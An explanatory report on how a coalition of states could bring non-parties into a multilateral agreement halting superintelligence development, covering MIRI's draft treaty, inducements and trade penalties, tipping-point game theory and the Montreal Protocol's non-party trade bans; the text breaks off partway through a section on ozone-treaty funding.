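# How a coalition could bring outside states into a multilateral AI agreement: shared computing, assistance, import bans and trade pressure

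## What would an AI agreement ask of states, and why would some stay outside?

Under an international treaty on dangerous AI, governments would accept limits on the AI systems that anyone in their territory may build. The most ambitious proposals grew out of a worry that developers might fail to control artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at every cognitive task. These proposals usually have a few powerful states join first and then bring in the rest. Bringing in the rest is hard because a treaty does not bind states that have not signed it.

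A party is a state that the agreement legally binds, and every other state is a non-party. The parties form a coalition when they act together towards non-parties. A holdout is a non-party that stays outside although the coalition wants it in. To bring a holdout in, the coalition can offer inducements, which are benefits of joining, or impose penalties, which are disadvantages of staying out.

### The agreements of late 2026

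No treaty in force limits how capable an AI system may become, and none penalises states for staying outside an AI regime. The nearest candidate is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. It is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty record listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Union, but not China. Signatories are bound only once they ratify, and only the European Union has done so, on 15 May 2026.

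The convention takes effect after five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. This kind of minimum is called a participation threshold. The European Union is not a member state, so the count towards those three is zero. The convention's chapters cover legal remedies, risk management, implementation and oversight, and none covers putting pressure on outsiders.

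The United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, have understandings with each other but no treaty. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on AI risks and agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Shenzhen in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Both understandings are bilateral, so neither involves persuading other states to join.

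### The most detailed proposal

The best source on what a real limit might involve is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains full articles with commentary. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing AI.

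Their main lever is compute, the processing power that goes into training and running AI systems. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, until it performs well. Developers do this on specialised AI chips, and a leading model takes thousands of them. Engineers measure the size of a training run by counting the arithmetic operations it uses, and the draft sorts runs by that count:

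- Above 10^24 operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must report the run in advance, open its code and data to inspection, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the spot.
- Below 10^22, anyone may train without asking.

Models that predate the agreement get a tighter ceiling of 10^23 operations for any further training.

A limit on operations is hard to enforce if nobody can see the chips, so the draft also regulates hardware. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Any group of connected chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would count as a supervised cluster and have to sit in a declared facility where inspectors can check what the chips are doing. The number 16 is based on how long a cluster of that size would take to reach the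 draft's limits on operations. Under realistic but favourable conditions, one H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10^16. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations undetected in roughly a week, but would need two years of continuous running to reach the prohibited level of 10^24.

The ceiling is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues counted as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. They also estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third each year. By those figures, a developer training at the legal ceiling could match DeepSeek-V3 by August 2026. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training and lets a technical body lower the thresholds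 quickly.

An Executive Council would hold power in the coalition. Its two initial members, the United States and China, would each have a veto, and other states could join the council later if both agreed. Parties could normally buy AI chips from one another, but sales to non-parties would be refused by default.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that parties would forgo useful AI capabilities, expose some secrets to inspectors and impose losses on industry and financial markets, and that the United States would give up its technological lead.

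### Why outsiders matter

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but whatever the exact numbers, a halt that only cautious countries join would let less cautious ones take the lead.

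In a follow-up post on non-parties, the MIRI Technical Governance Team describes several ways they could undermine an agreement. Most obviously, a non-party could build a superintelligence itself, in data centres that inspectors cannot enter. Research outside the coalition on chips and algorithms could also shrink the cluster that a dangerous project needs until supervision of large clusters no longer caught it, though the team thinks a state short of compute would need many years for this. A party that wanted to cheat could also move its forbidden work to a non-party, leaving none on its own territory.

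People can also move to countries with no restrictions. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and repeat a common belief that only some hundreds of people are critical to the most advanced work. If a few dozen of those critical people moved, they would take a good part of the world's expertise with them, and governments in the coalition would notice the loss.

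Staying outside also gives a country's firms a commercial advantage. They pay nothing for inspections and may sell more capable models, so they can undercut regulated rivals, who then have a reason to lobby their own governments against joining. The coalition also has to keep checking that even harmless non-parties remain harmless. This monitoring costs the most at the start, when a few members have to watch many outside states.

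These problems vary by country. A country with no large data centres matters mainly as a possible refuge for researchers or hidden projects. A country with hundreds of thousands of AI chips could break the halt on its own, and the MIRI team calls the membership of such countries vital. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status makes ordinary membership difficult. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the nuclear arrangement, in which Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts international inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

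### Why a state might stay out

Even a government that fully believes in the danger may have a reason to stay outside. If the halt holds, nobody builds a superintelligence, and a country that never signed is just as safe as the countries that did, while its own laboratories carry on. This is free riding, which means benefiting from other states' restraint without accepting any oneself. The temptation should be strongest for small states, which can tell themselves that their absence changes nothing. A country big enough to wreck the halt by leaving it can rely less on that safety.

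Compliance also takes money and effort. Under the draft, a party has 120 days to find, register and consolidate every cluster above the limit. It must also put an agency in charge of policing research and pass whatever laws that agency needs. The MIRI team expects smaller countries to hesitate especially over the expense of monitoring, because it is large relative to their economies and they have less intelligence capacity. The draft partly addresses this by having only members of the Executive Council pay into the coalition's regular budget, but each party would still be responsible for its domestic work.

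Governments may distrust both each other and the inspectors. Scher and colleagues assume that China and the United States will each suspect the other of hiding chips. Governments may also fear inspectors entering data centres that hold commercial and military secrets. The draft allows lighter access at sensitive sites, though according to its commentary this unequal treatment could itself look unfair. Events in November 2026 give some sense of how much distrust already exists. AsiaOne reported that in the same week as the Shenzhen understanding, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in other countries. Bessent described America's technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

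Some states will stay outside because they hope to reach superintelligence first. A state that thinks it can do so before anyone can stop it may race, and the MIRI team worries that others, unsure of stopping it, would then abandon the agreement and race as well. Trump expressed a milder version of this motive in September 2026. He said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

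But a government that doubts the risk sees the agreement's burdens and no safety in return. Scher and colleagues accept that, as of mid-2025, neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to stop. They cite, among other evidence, a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. They rightly read this as serious concern, but a sceptical minister could equally point out that most respondents put the chance lower.

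Finally, governments dislike rules that somebody else wrote. At the November summit, Trump said the United States opposed any form of "globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). Third countries could object more strongly to the MIRI draft, because American and Chinese inspectors could refuse to let a Brazilian or French laboratory begin a medium-sized training run, and neither Brazil nor France would have a vote on the council. Scher and colleagues expect powerful states to join only if it suits their security and economic interests, and leave the council's eventual membership to negotiation.

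### What the coalition would offer and threaten

The two MIRI texts name these inducements:

- use of the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial AI applications
- technical assistance for lower-income countries, and cost-sharing by wealthier parties
- monitoring groundwork that the founders lay early, which makes it cheaper to join later
- permission to make, own and run AI chips under supervision, without a hostile response from other states
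- security benefits, which the authors do not spell out

And these penalties:

- import bans on AI services from non-party countries, and blacklisting of those services
- denial of AI chips and of the equipment to make them
- restrictions on raw materials and other inputs to the AI supply chain
- trade restrictions, economic sanctions and visa bans, where inducements fail
- disruption or sabotage of prohibited research

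Sabotage is a strange item in a list of reasons to join, because the risk of it depends on what a state does, whether or not it is a member. Under the draft, a party that moved towards superintelligence would face the same escalation as an outsider, from sanctions through cyber operations to the seizure of hardware. A holdout with no AI programme would have nothing to fear from it. Permission to own chips is also an odd incentive, because countries can already own AI chips without asking anyone. The coalition would have to take that freedom away from outsiders before it could return it as a reward. To a state that already has large data centres, this would feel much more like a threat than a reward.

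An inducement also has to be something the coalition can withhold, which economists call an excludable benefit. Time on a supervised cluster qualifies because the operator can refuse a customer. Open-weight models don't qualify, because their developers have published the trained parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can feasibly stop people from using the models already released. Safety from superintelligence is not excludable either, which makes free riding possible.

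The MIRI team's post presents cluster access as a reward for joining, but the draft treaty does not stop non-parties from renting chips remotely inside the coalition, so long as inspectors can monitor the use. The commentary mentions a ban on such rentals only as a further step. Without that ban, a state could stay outside, avoid the obligations and still get much of the reward.

Scher and colleagues nonetheless expect that a coalition that included both the United States and China would attract nearly every other state. They base this forecast on the two countries' influence and lead in AI, and on other governments coming to understand the risks. No such coalition exists yet.

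Scher and colleagues at MIRI use the Non-Proliferation Treaty as their benchmark for membership. With 191 parties, it is about as close to universal as treaties get. Yet India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever signing it, and North Korea built them after signing and then leaving. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence from any such country comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. By their own standard, the coalition would have to match the treaty's membership and also be able to stop the last few holdouts from building a superintelligence.

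## How many states must join before the rest follow?

Scher and colleagues expect almost every state to follow the United States and China into an agreement. For that to happen, staying out has to become less attractive as the coalition grows. The coalition may then reach a tipping point, the number of members beyond which each remaining state does better by joining. Below that number, a coalition can fail even if every state would gain if all of them joined, because each state waits for the others.

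*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) works out the tipping point in a simple case. A coalition supplies a global public good, which benefits every country whether or not that country contributes, and puts tariffs on imports from countries that don't. Barrett and Dannenberg had climate change in mind, but safety from superintelligence is also a global public good, and governments could link it to trade in the same way.

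### The payoffs

Barrett and Dannenberg start with N identical countries that all trade with each other. Each country can tax imports from any other, and what it gets from each trading partner depends on what the two of them do:

- a, if it taxes the partner's goods and the partner leaves its goods untaxed
- b, if neither taxes the other
- c, if both tax each other
- d, if only the partner imposes a tax

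Each country is tempted to tax the other's goods, but both prefer free trade to tariffs on both sides. They can usually keep trade free because each can answer a tariff with one of its own.

Cooperation on the public good is harder. Each country either contributes, which gives β to every country including itself, or keeps a private benefit α. Barrett and Dannenberg assume that βN > α > β, so each contribution benefits the N countries as a group but leaves the contributor worse off. The gain from free riding is α − β. In an AI agreement, α would stand for the profits and power a country expects from unrestricted development, and β for the extra safety its restraint brings to each country.

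Without a link to trade, no state in this model contributes. The big climate treaties seem to fit this pattern. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* compares the emissions of countries in the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement with weighted averages for non-participants, and finds no distinguishable effect of taking part. The paper's explanation is that members could punish a defector only by letting the treaty fail, which would hurt everyone. With a tariff, members could target the defector instead.

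### If outsiders do not retaliate

Members of the linked agreement contribute to the public good, trade freely with one another and tax imports from everyone else. Suppose for now that outsiders have promised not to answer with tariffs of their own. A country that sees k other countries in the coalition then does better by joining if

(b − d)k + (a − b)(N − 1 − k) > α − β

The left side is the joining state's gain in trade. Each of the k members stops taxing the state's goods, which is worth b − d per member. The state can also start taxing goods from each of the N − 1 − k outsiders without punishment, which is worth a − b per outsider. The right side is the gain from free riding that the state gives up by joining.

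If no other country has joined, the left side is (a − b)(N − 1), the reward for founding the coalition alone. If all the others have joined, it is (b − d)(N − 1), the cost of being the last holdout. Comparing these two amounts with α − β produces four possible games:

| Does founding alone pay? | Does joining last pay? | Game | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Prisoner's dilemma | Nobody joins |
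| Yes | No | Chicken | Some countries join and the rest stay out |
| No | Yes | Coordination | Everybody joins or nobody does |
| Yes | Yes | Cooperation | Everybody joins |

The coalition has to reach a tipping point only in the coordination game. In the cooperation game, one founder is enough because it benefits even if no other state follows.

### If outsiders retaliate

Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that outsiders would keep their promise not to retaliate. A country refrains from taxing another's goods because it expects a tariff in return. Once the coalition has imposed a tariff on its goods, an outsider no longer has that reason to refrain. If the outsider retaliates, its trade with a member is worth c to each.

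A country that joins k others now gets

β(k + 1) + bk + c(N − 1 − k)

and a country that stays out gets

α + βk + b(N − 1 − k) + ck

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves (b − c)(2k − (N − 1)) − (α − β). Joining and staying out are equally good when this is zero, which gives the tipping point:

k = (N − 1)/2 + (α − β)/(2(b − c))

The threshold is always more than half of the other countries, because α is greater than β and b is greater than c. By joining, a country gains free trade with the members and loses it with the outsiders. If the other countries are evenly split, the gain and the loss cancel out, but the country still gives up the benefits of free riding. So more than half of the others must be members before joining makes it better off. If α − β is greater than (b − c)(N − 1), even a coalition of all the others isn't enough, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

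The less countries value trade with each other, the bigger the coalition must be before the rest join. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment used N = 5, α = 5, β = 2 and c = 0, and set b, the value of free trade, at either 3 or 1. With b = 3, the tipping point is 2 + 3/6 = 2.5, so a country joins once three others have. With b = 1, it is 2 + 3/2 = 3.5, so all four others must join first.

Retaliation also removes the reward for going first. With b = 3, and with a = 4 and d = −1 chosen for illustration, each country gets 17 if there is no coalition. A lone founder gets 18 if nobody retaliates, so it has a reason to start, but it gets only 2 if everybody retaliates. Barrett and Dannenberg prove that retaliation turns every cooperation game into either a coordination game or a prisoner's dilemma, so a coalition that starts small may no longer grow by itself.

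Uncertainty makes this worse. A government with no idea what the others will do might give each of them a 50% chance of joining. It would then expect half of them to join, which is always too few, so staying out would be safer.

### Paying states to join

Barrett and Dannenberg model only penalties, but their formula has room for inducements too. The following extension is not in their paper. Suppose that each member receives a benefit worth m that outsiders don't get, such as time on a shared computing cluster. The gain from free riding falls from α − β to α − β − m, and the tipping point becomes

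k = (N − 1)/2 + (α − β − m)/(2(b − c))

With m = 2, the tipping point in the harder case (b = 1) drops from 3.5 to 2.5, so three other states are enough instead of four. In the easier case, it drops only from 2.5 to about 2.2, so three are still needed. The tipping point falls below half of the other states only if m is greater than α − β, which means the coalition would have to give a state more than its whole gain from free riding.

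The costs of membership count as a negative m. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an AI restraint agreement in which each country pays for monitoring and refuses to take part if the bill exceeds its gain from cooperation. In the paper's worked example, the monitoring that countries will pay for takes 18 months on average to catch a secret project.

Someone has to pay for the benefit m. If the members share the cost equally, each pays 2 and receives 2, so none of them gains. If one rich state pays for everyone, it may end up worse off than with no coalition. In the harder case, each country gets 14 in a full coalition and 9 with no coalition. A single sponsor that gave 2 to each of the four others would be left with 6. Two sponsors that split the cost of paying the other three would keep 11 each, which is better than 9. But if one of them could leave while everyone else stayed, it would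 get 13, so the free-riding problem can return as a dispute over who pays. In-kind benefits may ease the problem if a computing cluster is worth more to the states given access than it costs the states that provide it.

Poor states may not be the only ones that need an incentive to join. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a country so far ahead in AI that it would rather race than sign a treaty. The country behind could then offer concessions to bring the leader in. These might not always be necessary, because under plausible assumptions about the value of winning and the risk of catastrophe, even a country with an 80% chance of winning the race could prefer the treaty.

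### The experiment

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the model on 600 students at two German universities. The students played in fixed, anonymous groups of five and earned €0.04 for each token they won. They never saw the words "trade" or "public good". In each round they handed in a red card to contribute or a black card not to. Each group played five rounds of the unlinked game, then voted on whether to play the linked game for the next five. It voted again after every five rounds, for four votes in all.

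Under the unilateral rule, a single vote put the whole group into the linked game, and everyone could then play either card. Under the multilateral rule, the linked game started only if at least three of the five players voted for it when trade was valuable, or at least four when it was not. Those who had voted for it then had to contribute. The multilateral rule works like a treaty whose participation threshold equals the tipping point.

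| Rule | Value of free trade | Groups that tried linking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | High (b = 3) | 19 of 20 | 15 succeeded and 4 failed |
| Multilateral | High (b = 3) | 19 of 20 | Almost all succeeded |
| Unilateral | Low (b = 1) | 20 of 20 | Fewer than half succeeded |
| Multilateral | Low (b = 1) | 15 of 20 | 15 succeeded |

The multilateral rule was safer but slower. When trade was worth little, all the unilateral groups entered the linked game after the first vote, compared with 40% of the multilateral groups. After the last vote, 75% of each were in the linked game. The multilateral groups in it earned the maximum of 14 tokens a round, while the unilateral ones averaged 12.4. When trade was worth a lot, the two rules did about equally well overall because the multilateral groups' late start offset their better coordination.

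In 15 of 18 cases where a unilateral group failed to coordinate early on, the group kept failing or gave up on linking. Multilateral groups that hesitated at first often linked later. For an AI coalition, this suggests that a botched launch could do more damage than a delay, though delay also has drawbacks if AI keeps advancing in the meantime.

Barrett and Dannenberg also tried a majority vote with no duty to contribute afterwards, but it did no better than the unilateral rule. The published version of their study, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements* (2022), concludes that success requires both agreement by a majority and a commitment that binds that majority. A summit declaration with many signatures would provide the agreement but not the binding commitment.

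This evidence comes from students who played for small sums, had equal stakes and were shown their payoffs. Governments would have to guess theirs. The design also guaranteed free trade to groups that left the issues unlinked, so it couldn't show how a failed attempt might damage trade afterwards. At least one real treaty fits the model, according to Barrett and Dannenberg, who interpret the ozone agreement, with its ban on trade with non-parties, as a case of tipping.

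### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus (2015) helped popularize the idea of recruiting through tariffs. In *Climate Clubs*, he proposed that a group of countries agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries that don't take part. In his simulation, which divided the world into 15 regions, a relatively low tariff was enough for high participation at carbon prices up to about $50 a ton. Without penalties, his simplified model with identical countries produced stable coalitions of only two or three countries.

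Nordhaus estimates that with a 2% tariff, the United States would lose $10 billion a year as the only country outside the club. As the only country inside, it would gain $23 billion a year, because it could tax everyone else's goods. This gain is the reward for founding alone that Barrett and Dannenberg describe, and it depends on other countries not retaliating. To prevent retaliation, Nordhaus proposes "climate amendments" to trade law that would permit the club's tariffs and prohibit countermeasures. Countries would have to accept the amendments before the club started.

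That seems like a lot to assume for AI, because the United States and China would have to agree in advance not to retaliate against penalties that might be aimed at them. The $50 limit is another reason for caution, because a higher carbon price raises the gain from free riding until a small tariff no longer offsets it. The government of a leading AI power would probably see giving up superintelligence as a far greater sacrifice than accepting a carbon price.

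Nordhaus's tariffs also make money for the countries that impose them, but many of the penalties in AI proposals would not. A coalition that refuses to sell chips loses the sales, and one that bans foreign AI services loses the use of them. *Climate clubs in the laboratory* (Casari and Tavoni, 2024) tested a club under these less favorable conditions. In the experiment, 315 students in Bologna played in groups of three, representing a small, a medium-sized and a large country. Club members contributed and had to punish anyone who didn't. The punisher lost 1 point for each punishment, and the target could strike back. The club raised cooperation compared with a purely voluntary game, but the group's total earnings didn't rise, presumably because punishment used up the gains.

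Nordhaus is wary of payments to members. In his example, three regions share a surplus of 300 equally and make decisions by majority vote. Two of them can vote to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and a new majority can overturn any later split in the same way. His club therefore has no side payments, although he would exempt very poor countries from its obligations until they reach middle income. An AI coalition that relied heavily on payments to members (m) would face the same dispute over shares.

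### A coalition without the superpowers

The MIRI draft starts with the United States and China, while a rival idea starts with middle powers, countries that have some economic weight but no realistic chance of winning a race to superintelligence. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes their position as bleak, since they are largely unable to pressure a superpower on their own. They could side with one superpower and hope that it wins, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". But even if it did, it would still have to keep its superintelligence under control.

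The same team later designed an agreement that middle powers could launch by themselves. It would take effect once the signatories made up at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. On recent figures, the European Union and India would just about meet both conditions. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. If a country then pursued dangerous research outside the agreed verification system, all the members would escalate together:

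1. stronger export controls
2. targeted sanctions
3. broad embargoes
4. complete economic isolation

In extreme cases the agreement would treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and members could claim a right to self-defence.

Barrett and Dannenberg's formula suggests that a coalition of 20% is much too small to tip the others into joining. In their groups of five, that would be a coalition of one player. Another player would get 7 tokens by joining it and 16 by staying out when trade was valuable, and 5 by joining and 10 by staying out when it wasn't.

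That comparison is a little unfair, because in the formula every outsider gets into a tariff war with every member. The middle-power agreement keeps its harshest penalties for countries that do dangerous research. Suppose the coalition penalised only a racing superpower, and all other countries went on trading freely with both sides. The superpower would then lose no trade by joining, and it would do better to give in once

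k(b − c) > α − β

This also goes beyond the published model. With the experiment's numbers, two other states would now be enough when b = 3, instead of three. When b = 1, it would still take all four. So a minority coalition could work, but only against a country whose trade with the members is worth a great deal compared with what it hopes to get from AI.

Superpowers are unlikely to be such countries. A large economy depends less on any one group of partners, which is why Casari and Tavoni had each punishment take 2 points from a large country and 8 from a small one. And if a government believes that superintelligence would bring lasting supremacy, its α is enormous. The designers of the middle-power agreement concede that even complete isolation might then fail, so they want countries to adopt the agreement early.

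The coalition would also have to survive the superpowers' response. Under the plan, members would share the losses from retaliation. But the United States could get a single member to leave by offering it a good deal or threatening it alone. One of the plan's designers has acknowledged that the first version doesn't deal with this and has suggested heavy penalties for members that defect.

The middle-power designers have a plausible account of how the coalition could grow. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output and China about a sixth, so all the other countries together produce more than half. If enough of them joined, each superpower could badly weaken the other by joining too, and the last holdout would face the rest of the world alone. The difficulty is getting from 20% to that point. Barrett and Dannenberg would set the participation threshold at the tipping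 point, so that no country bears the burden of belonging to a small coalition. The middle-power designers set theirs at a level that can be reached without a superpower, and accept that members will have obligations while most of the world is still outside. They could reduce this danger by setting a second, higher threshold for the trade penalties, but the coalition would have less to threaten outsiders with until it reached that threshold.

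Trade pressure from states with 20% of the world economy therefore looks too weak to stop a superpower that wants to race, though it might help persuade one that already has doubts about racing.

Many middle powers may not want to sign a treaty that might lead to an embargo on the United States. Forethought advises them to help the United States and to use its need for their help against China as leverage. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends that they build enough capacity and bargaining power to avoid subordination, and warns against cutting valuable partnerships. A government that followed either piece of advice would hesitate to sign.

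### Unequal states and a single holdout

Barrett and Dannenberg acknowledge that differences between countries would change the tipping point. With unequal states, there may be no single tipping point. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) models NATO members deciding whether to enforce a norm against a powerful state. Each member has its own threshold, and one that cares strongly about the norm acts even if no other member does.

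The mix of thresholds can matter more than the average. Suppose five states will join once 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 others have, respectively. The first joins, which brings in the second, and so on until all five are in. If the second state's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first would join and nobody would follow. An AI coalition would therefore want to identify the governments willing to join second and third and recruit them early.

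The coalition could also ask less of some states. *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024) extends Nordhaus's club with a second tier of countries, which need only match a fixed fraction of the core's carbon price to avoid tariffs. In the model, the stable core contains only the United States and the European Union, yet the world cuts emissions four and a half times as much as it would without coordination. Partial effort helps the climate because each ton of emissions avoided reduces warming. A country that only partly complied with a halt on superintelligence might not help at all, although the coalition could still ask less of countries with few chips.

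The same difference undermines the way Barrett and Dannenberg model the public good. Each contribution in their model adds the same amount, so a coalition with one holdout still delivers most of the benefit. MIRI argues that a single reckless project could cancel out everyone else's caution. A rough way to include this is to pay out the public good (10 for each country in the experiment) only if all five countries contribute. With b = 3, the tipping point stays at three others. But if the last country refuses to join, the four members get 9 each instead of the 17 they would get in the original model. This leaves them worse off than with no coalition, which would also have given them 17 each.

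The holdout is also worse off if it refuses. It gets 5 by staying out and 22 by joining, whereas in the original game it gets 13 by staying out. So a holdout that understands its own importance has more reason to join than Barrett and Dannenberg's formula suggests. One that doubts the danger or expects to control what it builds may still refuse, because it won't believe that staying out would leave it with only 5. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly concludes that a moratorium can be in a superpower's own interest once the expected cost of uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the expected benefit of geopolitical supremacy. According to the paper, the room for this is currently limited but may be growing.

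Members can also cheat, and an agreement can make cheating unattractive without making it difficult. In the worked example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the minimum monitoring needed to make secret development not worth the risk would still let about 68% of attempts succeed. That may be tolerable for a tariff agreement, where other members can respond in the next round, but they might have no chance to respond once a country has secretly built superintelligence.

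A coalition that faces a determined holdout may therefore need to stop it by other means, including force. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that leaders might not follow through, which would make the threat empty. But it suggests that leaders worried enough to halt their own AI programmes would probably be worried enough to enforce the halt on others.

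## How did the ozone and chemical weapons treaties bring in nearly every state?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam and for cleaning electronics, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. Within a decade, the production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80%, according to Dugoua (2021). Every member of the United Nations has since joined the protocol, which Barrett and Dannenberg interpret as a case of tipping.

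The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 parties. Both it and the Montreal Protocol restrict trade with non-parties, and advocates of similar rules elsewhere often cite them. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (de Anzizu, 2023), a note for negotiators of a plastics treaty, credits the trade rules with the Protocol's universal membership. But states could also have joined because the Protocol paid poorer countries to comply and gave them ten extra years to do it, or because the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica had alarmed the public.

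### How the ozone trade bans worked

The Protocol took effect on 1 January 1989. It could do so only once eleven states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption in 1986 had ratified it, so the coalition covered most of the market before its members had any obligations. Developed countries first promised to halve their production and consumption of CFCs by 1998, and later agreed to stop almost entirely by the end of 1995.

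Article 4 contains the rules for non-parties. In the original wording, which appears in UNEP's *Article 4* (UNEP, the United Nations Environment Programme, runs the treaty's secretariat), the pressure on outsiders built up in stages:

1. Within a year of the Protocol taking effect, parties had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties.
2. From 1 January 1993, developing countries in the Protocol could not export the chemicals to non-parties.
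3. Within three years, the parties had to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. They then had a year to stop importing those products from non-parties.
4. Within five years, they had to decide whether they could also restrict products made with the chemicals but not containing them.

The Protocol's original text let rich countries keep exporting to non-parties. It defined a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 exports to non-parties could not be subtracted. A country that produced 100 tonnes and sold 20 abroad would therefore have consumed 80 tonnes if the buyer was a party and 100 if it was not. This gave exporters a reason to get their customers' governments to join. The parties later replaced the rule with a ban on exporting the original chemicals to any non-party from 1993.

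The list of products took effect in May 1992 and had six categories: vehicle air conditioners, refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment, non-medical aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pipe covers, and pre-polymers, which are ingredients for plastics. Parties could opt out by objecting to the list. They never drew up similar lists for chemicals added to the Protocol later. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), the main producers had joined by then, and the chemicals were due to be phased out before any product ban could start.

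The fourth stage never happened. In the late 1980s, manufacturers used CFCs to make a huge range of goods, from circuit boards to flash-frozen food. The Protocol's technical panel studied a ban on such goods in 1993 and found that customs officers could detect traces of the chemicals in some of them only at great expense. Others, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, contained no traces to detect. The panel advised against a ban because the cost of testing far outweighed the benefit to the ozone layer, and the parties agreed.

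Article 4 also requires parties to discourage exports to non-parties of technology for making or using the chemicals. Parties must not subsidise or insure exports that would help non-parties produce them. Equipment for recycling or destroying the chemicals is exempt, as is anything that helps develop alternatives.

The bans exempt a non-party if it has submitted data showing that it fully complies with the Protocol's limits and a meeting of the parties finds that it does. This is an early form of jurisdictional certification, in which an international body finds that a state's own rules meet the agreed standard. The original exemption covered only imports from the complying state, while UNEP's current text also covers exports to it. Because of the exemption, the penalty depends on what a state does with the chemicals rather than on whether it has signed, which also makes the bans easier to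 defend under world trade law.

Under the Montreal Protocol, a state can be a party for one chemical and a non-party for another, because governments ratify each amendment separately. A government that has not accepted the controls on a chemical counts as a non-party when parties trade in that chemical. In 1997 the Protocol had 163 parties, but only 116 had ratified its 1990 amendment and 72 its 1992 amendment. The parties could therefore apply the same trade pressure again each time they added chemicals.

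### Why South Korea joined

South Korea joined the Protocol in 1992 and is the best example of a country that seems to have done so because of the trade rules. In 1990 it made 52% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used, up from 36% a year earlier, and could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected switching to substitutes to cost much more than it would get in aid. But it had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and its main markets, the United States and Europe, were both in the Protocol.

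Korean factories used CFCs largely to clean electronic parts, so the ban on trade in products made with CFCs was the rule that most threatened these exports. The parties abandoned that ban a year after Korea joined, and it would have been close to unenforceable. But in 1992 nobody could be sure that the parties would drop it, so it may still have helped to bring in an important producer.

It is hard to know how much weight to give this, because the OECD lists several other reasons Korea might have had, including public concern, technical help and signals from multinational companies that the chemicals would be phased out. A firm that expects its customers to stop buying CFC-based goods has a reason to switch even if its government does not join the treaty.

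The negotiators later disagreed about the purpose of the bans. Some said the main aim was to get as many states as possible to join. Others said the bans were mainly meant to stop companies from moving their factories to non-parties, and that wider membership was a side effect. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, gave both reasons in his 1991 history. The second aim is easier to check, and the OECD found very few documented cases of companies relocating to escape the controls. But there would also have been few cases if nearly every country had joined for some other reason, because companies would have had few places to go.

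### What the money bought

When the first import ban began in January 1990, very few developing countries apart from Mexico had joined. The ten-year grace period and the trade rules had not been enough to attract the others. India and China, which together had nearly 40% of the world's population, said they would join only if they got adequate financial help. They had leverage because their home markets were large enough to support their own CFC industries. If they had kept expanding those industries, the cuts in rich countries would have achieved little.

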